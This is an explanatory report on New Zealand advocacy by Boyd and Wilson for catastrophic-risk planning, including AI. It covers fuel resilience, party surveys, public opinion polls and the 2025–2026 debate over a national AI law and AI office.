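The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required US officials to assess the risks from pandemics, climate change, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes and AI. Boyd and Wilson also valued its provisions on meeting people's basic needs in a catastrophe. The Act puts no limits on AI developers.

The Department of Homeland Security commissioned the assessment from RAND (2024). RAND announced it in the newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), describing the six threats as serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization". Boyd and Wilson wrote on the Adapt Research blog that it was the first comprehensive assessment of these risks that the US government had ordered.

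RAND's study gave them an official precedent for considering AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which they had wanted New Zealand to do since 2020. They relied on it less for evidence about AI. In their 2025 article, they cited it on engineered pandemics but used a separate RAND report on extinction risk for failures of advanced AI.

The early 2023 Briefing suggested only that New Zealand "consider adopting a form of" the Act. In 2025 Boyd and Wilson were a little more specific, saying the law should define basic needs, such as water, food, shelter and energy, and require their supply throughout a global catastrophe.

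A law like this would suit a small country. New Zealand could use RAND's global analysis and pay only for a study of local effects, such as how long the country could manage without imports. For AI, though, the law would probably produce a chapter in a report, which ministers could ignore.

Boyd and Wilson exaggerated when they cited the American and British examples to show that taking such risks seriously has become "standard practice among comparable nations". Both countries are far larger than New Zealand and have nuclear weapons and frontier AI laboratories. Finland, which they also cited, is much closer in size. Its government had mapped four scenarios for 2045, and they took some measures from its report that would help in any crisis, such as economic security, defence and education.

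### Citizens' assemblies and Polis

Boyd also thinks governments should have voters' consent for how they handle catastrophic risk. In a forum comment, he wrote that a government should neglect a risk only if it has evidence that voters would approve. In 2025, he and Wilson criticised officials for being reluctant to scare the public and asked for open discussion of what resilience costs and who should pay.

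The early 2023 Briefing suggested detailed surveys, a process similar to Polis, and citizens' assemblies, in which a group of ordinary people studies an issue and makes recommendations. Polis is an online platform where people vote on each other's short statements. It groups people who vote alike and highlights statements with support across the groups. According to the Briefing, Taiwan had used Polis more than 100 times in making policy.

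None of this is specific to AI. An assembly could usefully decide whether hospitals or power companies may run AI systems that staff cannot override, since that depends partly on how much risk people will accept. It would be less useful for estimating the chance that such a system fails. The evidence that public engagement saves lives is also indirect. The 2026 press release mentions the researchers' finding that more democratic island nations had fewer Covid-19 deaths, but a country can be democratic without holding a citizens' assembly.

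### Food, fuel and communications

The largest part of Boyd and Wilson's programme is about surviving a collapse in trade. They developed much of it in the Aotearoa NZ Catastrophe Resilience Project, which mostly studied the effects of a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere. *Submission to the New Zealand Government* describes the project as independent and philanthropically funded.

In 2025 they called for a "Plan B" that would keep basic services going at a minimum level when the usual systems fail. It would include:

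- more varied crops and a national food security strategy
- minimum fuel reserves for farming and transport
- biofuel from local canola, tallow or wood
- reliable shipping between the North and South Islands
- backup communications, and a way to make payments offline.

They suggested borrowing to build these quickly, so that future citizens who benefit would share the cost, and perhaps using taxes on tobacco, alcohol, gambling and junk food. To justify the spending, they cited a United Nations estimate that each dollar invested in resilience returns $15 on average. That average is weak evidence of the return on preparing for an AI catastrophe, because none has ever happened.

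In 2025 the two men also took these ideas directly to officials. They spoke to Canterbury's regional council in support of a food resilience strategy and made submissions on the government's draft fuel and infrastructure plans, according to Adapt Research. In *Majority public support for government action on catastrophic risks*, Kerr, Boyd and Wilson (2025) urged the government to move beyond analysis and named energy security and industrial inputs for food production as weak points.

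Fuel is the clearest case. New Zealand imports all its refined fuel, and Boyd warned of this weakness in 2023, before the Hormuz fuel crisis of 2026. Without diesel, farmers cannot run their machinery and trucks cannot deliver food. In a forum comment, Boyd wrote that "surprisingly little biofuel would be needed" if it were reserved for farming and food transport and farmers chose their crops well.

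### An illustration: AI helps someone engineer a pandemic

In a hypothetical example, a small group overseas uses a freely downloadable AI model to help design a dangerous virus, then releases the virus. Wilson and colleagues warned in August 2025 that AI could cause pandemics of this kind. The disease spreads through the world's major ports and crews stop sailing. New Zealand closes its border in time to keep the virus out, but fuel tankers stop arriving.

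The commissioner would have to act years earlier. Health officials plan for disease, and the business ministry promotes AI, so perhaps neither would feel responsible for a disease that AI helped to create. A commissioner could tell Parliament about this gap and ask who will fill it, but could not order anyone to fill it.

A public register would list the scenario's estimated likelihood and impact. Scientists could challenge the estimates, and hospitals, farmers and shipping companies could make their own plans. A vulnerability register would record the dependence on imported diesel even if nobody had thought of an AI-designed virus.

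**An AI rule** is the only one of the four measures that might prevent the outbreak. It could require developers to test, before releasing a model, whether it helps people make biological weapons. Boyd has not proposed this rule. New Zealand could not enforce it alone against a foreign developer, so it would depend on other governments or an international agreement, and even then it might not work. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, surveyed 24 American experts to find the most promising measures, because it was still uncertain how well any of them work.

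**A fuel reserve** could prevent a famine while the border is closed, though it would not protect against the virus. According to Adapt Research, New Zealand uses more than 3.7 billion litres of diesel a year and has only 21 days' supply onshore. At that rate of use, the supply is roughly 213 million litres.

If the government reserved diesel for farming and food transport, and these needed a tenth of normal consumption (an assumption for illustration), the same stock would last about 210 days, or seven months. A full year would take 370 million litres, so the country would need to store about 157 million litres more or make that much biofuel. It would also need to start rationing on the first day, because each week of normal use would burn ten weeks' worth of the emergency supply.

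## How did politicians, the public and other experts respond?

New Zealand's politicians have said little about the idea that AI could cause a catastrophe. Most of the public supports planning for catastrophic risks in general, but that doesn't necessarily mean they support AI law. Other experts have campaigned for AI regulation more directly than Boyd has, mainly because of harms that are already happening. There is no known evidence that Boyd changed any party's AI policy.

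### The 2023 survey of political parties

Before the October 2023 general election, the PHCC sent questions to the five parties then in Parliament, and all had replied by early July. Boyd and four co-authors analysed the answers on catastrophic risk in *Where do the parties stand?* (Wilson, Broadbent and colleagues, 2023).

They had asked whether each party would favour a law like the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, and gave climate change, nuclear war and out-of-control AI as risks it could cover. They also asked which of each party's policies would make the country more resilient to long-term global risks.

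| Party | A US-style Act | Policies for resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Labour (then in government) | Did not say | Cut emissions; protect infrastructure from storms and cyber-attacks |
| Green | No plans for one, but promised long-term planning for disasters and pandemics | Adapt to climate change; stay out of the AUKUS military pact |
| National | No plans for one | Grow the economy, so that the country can afford resilient infrastructure |
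| ACT | Did not say | Build infrastructure that withstands storms |
| Te Pāti Māori | Would consider one | Reduce inequality and climate change; adopt military neutrality |

Only ACT, a small free-market party, mentioned AI, saying it "currently has no views" on out-of-control AI or nuclear war. Wilson and colleagues found this refreshingly transparent. They thought National's answer was the most simplistic of the five. The omissions surprised them so soon after Covid-19 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and only weeks after experts had publicly warned of extinction from AI. They concluded that the parties did not see global catastrophic risks as a distinct category that needs systematic planning. In the Public Health Communication Centre's press release *Will NZ's Next Government Face Up To Future Catastrophic Risks?*, Wilson called the lack of long-term thinking "very concerning".

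The parties' silence on AI is weaker evidence than it looks, because AI was just one of three examples in a question about a foreign law, and most parties answered in a few sentences. They might have said more if asked directly about AI. The survey also left out New Zealand First, which had no MPs at the time but joined National and ACT in government after the election.

### Public opinion

Kerr, Boyd and Wilson surveyed 1,012 adults in 2024, weighting the sample to match the population by age, gender, education and ethnicity, and published the results in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025. They found that 66% supported specific government plans for catastrophic risks and 60% supported a dedicated commission or agency to monitor and report on them. Between 8% and 15% were opposed, and about a quarter were neutral or unsure. The margin of error for a random sample of this size is about three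 percentage points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain either majority.

Support rose with age, education and income, but trust in scientists was the strongest predictor. Political orientation made no major difference, so a party on the left or right could adopt the idea without offending its own voters. However, people who support a plan in a survey may not be willing to pay for it.

According to the University of Otago, the survey item on government plans gave two examples, a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere and the release of a bioengineered disease. Only the item on a commission gave rogue AI as an example, listing it after bioweapons and nuclear war, so someone who feared nuclear war but thought rogue AI was nonsense could still have said yes. The commission would also only monitor and report. The survey therefore shows majority support for a commission whose work might include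 AI, but does not measure support for regulating AI.

Two other polls are closer to the subject, though neither shows which rules people want. Kerr and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos for the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which found overwhelming support for the government taking responsibility for threats from emerging technologies. Birchall (2023) reported with some regret in *New Zealand's AI future* that a separate Ipsos survey had found New Zealanders more sceptical of AI than people in other countries.

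### Government policy from 2023 to 2026

In November 2023, governments at a British summit on AI safety signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that the most capable AI might cause catastrophic harm. The Science Media Centre noted that New Zealand was not among the 29 signatories, although Australia was. New Zealand was between governments that week, which may explain its absence.

New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2024. Judith Collins, the minister for science, innovation and technology and for digitising government, announced the decision, according to interest.co.nz's *GPT-4 takes a look at the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety* (2024). This is the closest the government has come to endorsing Boyd's view of AI. But the declaration imposes no legal duties, and the government took a different approach at home. In a Cabinet paper the same year, Collins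 set out a light-touch policy, under which the government relies on existing law and adds AI rules only where it sees a need.

The government released its first national AI strategy in July 2025. The strategy kept the government's light-touch approach and aimed to make New Zealand a "sophisticated adopter" of tools built elsewhere, according to News Wire's *AI policy in New Zealand's 2026 election, party by party* (2026). Officials would update privacy, consumer and human rights rules as needed. A month later, officials did not treat AI as a possible source of catastrophe in the draft long-term insights briefing, even though their government had joined the declaration.

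AI became an election issue in 2026. National defended the strategy. Its technology spokesperson, Penny Simmonds, called it "proportionate to the risks that are there", warned against regulating "hypothetical scenarios" and rejected a separate AI office or safety agency. Her objection applies to Boyd's work because the AI catastrophe it considers has not happened. Governments also plan for future earthquakes and pandemics, but they have records of earlier ones to guide them.

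The New Zealand Labour Party promised an Office of AI. In *Making AI work for NZ* (2026), the party said that a senior minister would be accountable for the work and that National's approach left too many decisions to large technology companies. According to RNZ's *Labour promises to set up AI regulator, copyright rules if elected* (2026), Labour also promised an online safety regulator that would do more than enforce a social media ban for under-16s. Labour's technology spokesperson, Reuben Davidson, could not say what the plan would cost.

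The Greens went furthest, calling for an AI office that would grow into an independent commission, public registers of the AI systems government agencies use, and a right to challenge decisions made with AI. They also said New Zealand should refuse to buy or deploy autonomous weapons. ACT's leader, David Seymour, doubted the need for Labour's online safety regulator because the Department of Internal Affairs already had one, but he wanted somebody in government to monitor developments overseas.

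Some of these promises resemble things Boyd and Wilson had asked for. Labour's office would sit in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, one of three places the pair had suggested in 2020 for a unit on catastrophic risk. But when Labour launched its plan, it talked about jobs, creators' pay and power bills, and did not mention catastrophe or the two men. The Greens oppose autonomous weapons, which Boyd and Wilson had warned about in 2017, but that opposition is common around the world, and the Greens could have reached that position without Boyd.

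The 7 November election did not settle the matter, because the final count, on 27 November, produced a hung parliament. The governing coalition of National, ACT and New Zealand First needs the centrist Opportunity Party for a majority, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand PM says coalition negotiations could take time after election deadlock* (2026). Christopher Luxon stayed on as caretaker prime minister. Oliver (2026), in *Kingmaker or spoiler?*, thought a new government unlikely before the new year, and talks were continuing on 1 December. If they fail, the country may have to vote again.

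AI is unlikely to decide the outcome. The Opportunity Party lists five non-negotiable demands, on prices, clean politics, health, oceans and climate. If National leads the next government, the light-touch approach will probably continue unless a partner bargains for something else. New Zealand still has no AI statute.

### The case against a new AI law

Collins argued that New Zealand already has guardrails. A company that misuses personal data breaks the Privacy Act whether or not it uses AI, and one that misleads its customers breaks the Fair Trading Act. On this view, a separate AI law would duplicate existing duties and give businesses another reason to put off using AI.

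Matthew Birchall, a historian at the New Zealand Initiative, a business-funded think tank, worried that a new law would be too prescriptive. At a conference in Wellington in 2023, he often met an appetite for "heavy-handed regulation", usually modelled on the European Union's draft AI Act. He thought such rules were unlikely to keep up with the technology and might hold it back. He preferred the British proposal, which let existing regulators adapt their approach to how people use AI in each field.

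The EU Act's history partly supports him. The first draft in 2021 had no specific rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT, so lawmakers had to add them later. But flexible regulators can also fall behind if they lack staff or a clear duty to act.

Tom Barraclough, who founded the Brainbox Institute, a technology policy think tank, is more concerned with whether people can use the law they already have. In Memia's *Tom Barraclough*, a podcast interview, he said that many people never enforce their rights because courts are slow and a lawyer often costs more than the problem is worth. Anyone who wants to challenge a decision or comment on a bill must also first piece together statutes, regulations and internal policies from PDFs that do not link to one another. His company, Syncopate, turns such documents into linked data, so he has a commercial interest in this solution.

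Barraclough's point is a problem for both sides, though he was not arguing against an AI law. Existing law protects people poorly if few can afford to rely on it. A new AI statute would have the same weakness unless a regulator enforced it on people's behalf.

### The 2025 open letter

More than twenty AI experts asked for stronger rules in a 2025 open letter to Luxon and Labour's leader, Chris Hipkins. Andrew Lensen led it with Chris McGavin, his co-director at the company LensenMcGavin AI. In the Science Media Centre's *AI experts call for more regulation*, Lensen listed direct harms such as deepfakes, fraud and biased decisions, and subtler ones such as carbon emissions and interference with democracy. He said people asked him almost daily about the latest harms from AI.

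Cassandra Mudgway, a law lecturer at the University of Canterbury who also co-wrote the letter, gave the most specific answer to Collins. Making an intimate recording of someone without consent is a crime in New Zealand, but only if the victim was in a place where they could reasonably expect privacy. A deepfake involves no such place because the scene never happened. The Harmful Digital Communications Act can deal with some abusive content afterwards, but Parliament did not write it for tools that automate abuse across hundreds of accounts.

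Parliament can close a gap like this without a general AI law. A deepfakes bill from ACT's Laura McClure passed its first reading in May 2026. This somewhat supports the light-touch approach, although the bill was still before a select committee in October and the problem was well known before then.

The letter cited the EU AI Act, which sets stricter duties for riskier uses, as a model for a broader law. Under this approach, McGavin said, a spell checker would face few requirements compared with a facial recognition tool. He also recommended Australia's proposed mandatory guardrails, but did not want New Zealand to copy either model without regard to te Tiriti o Waitangi and Māori control of Māori data. Lensen thought the EU Act was a good starting point but more complex than New Zealand needs. Birchall's objection to the full European version therefore applies less to what Lensen wants.

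The signatories disagreed on some points. Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, warned that companies might leave countries with restrictive rules, and thought informed policymaking was more urgent than any particular law. Ali Knott, a professor of AI at Victoria University of Wellington, thought New Zealand did not need its own act to govern how multinational companies develop AI. He wanted a national oversight body to coordinate laws on how people use AI in New Zealand and to represent the country in talks between national AI safety institutes. New Zealand was missing those talks because it had no such institute.

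Both camps say they want businesses to adopt AI. McGavin argued that unclear rules had probably stifled innovation more than they had promoted it, and Olivia Erdelyi of the University of Canterbury said studies already showed that legal uncertainty was holding back adoption in New Zealand. Clear rules might help a cautious bank or hospital, but a small firm could find them expensive to follow. The effect would depend on details that the letter's supporters had not settled.

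### Calls for an AI office in 2026

The idea of a national body gained attention in July 2026, after Australia announced an Office of AI to coordinate AI policy and regulation. Tukaki (2026), in *Calls Grow for New Zealand to Establish a National Office of AI*, reported a fresh debate about whether New Zealand should do the same. Lensen told The Spinoff, in *If AI is about to upend everything, where's all the AI policy?*, that New Zealand "continues to fall behind on regulation". He now stressed the country's reputation, saying that its trading partners all had some form of AI rules and that New Zealand risked looking "like someone you don't want to trade with". He also wants an AI institute.

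Labour described its proposed AI office mainly as a coordinator, while the Greens wanted theirs to become independent. Boyd and Wilson's 2021 objections to a risk team inside the prime minister's department could also apply to an AI office there.

### Present harms and catastrophes

Boyd and the campaigners for an AI law share some concerns. He and Wilson wrote about bias in 2017 and the erosion of democracy in 2020, and both concerns are on Lensen's list. But Lensen argues mainly from harms that New Zealanders can already see, while Boyd argues from disasters that have not happened. Lensen's case is easier to prove and for a minister to act on. A deepfake victim can tell a select committee what happened, and officials can later check whether a new offence reduced the abuse.

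Rules designed for those harms might not prevent a catastrophe. A law that sets duties according to use could cover a hospital's diagnostic system or a police camera, but it would do little about a model that someone overseas downloads and uses to design a virus. The EU Act does require developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but Knott would leave this kind of regulation to international coalitions. Boyd also looked to international rules when he urged people to write to the United Nations.

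An oversight body like the one Knott proposed could serve both programmes, since the same staff could advise on deepfakes and bring back research on dangerous models from meetings with foreign safety institutes. Hema Sridhar, an adviser on future technologies at the University of Auckland's Koi Tū centre, argued in 2023 for measures that address immediate concerns and allow for long-term risks. Whether an AI office did both would depend on its mandate, and Labour's announcement did not mention catastrophic risk.

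Neither Boyd nor Wilson was among the experts whose comments the Science Media Centre published on the Bletchley summit or the open letter. Their campaign for a public risk register and a commissioner has had little visible contact with the concurrent campaign for an AI law.

### Should AI development slow down?

By September 2026, New Zealanders were also discussing whether the world should slow AI down. interest.co.nz's *The rest of the world has 'a far more engaged and proactive...'* covered Davidson's views on what the site called "overseas panic about AI's threat to humanity". In an announcement that month, Labour said, "We cannot turn back the clock on AI, and nor should we."

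The Greens did propose a different kind of pause. In July, after a large AI data centre was approved in Southland, they called for a one-year halt to new consents for such centres so that the government could write rules first. Their later demands for these centres concerned environmental assessments and renewable power. A halt in New Zealand would not noticeably affect how fast companies in California or China develop frontier AI. Every party with a published AI policy agreed that new data centres should bring their own electricity, which suggests that power supply was a main concern in the campaign's debate about AI.

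Boyd's known statements from 2026 are about the government's hazards report and the Hormuz fuel crisis, and he does not take a side on slowing AI in any of them. Wilson's known work from that year does not address slowing AI either.
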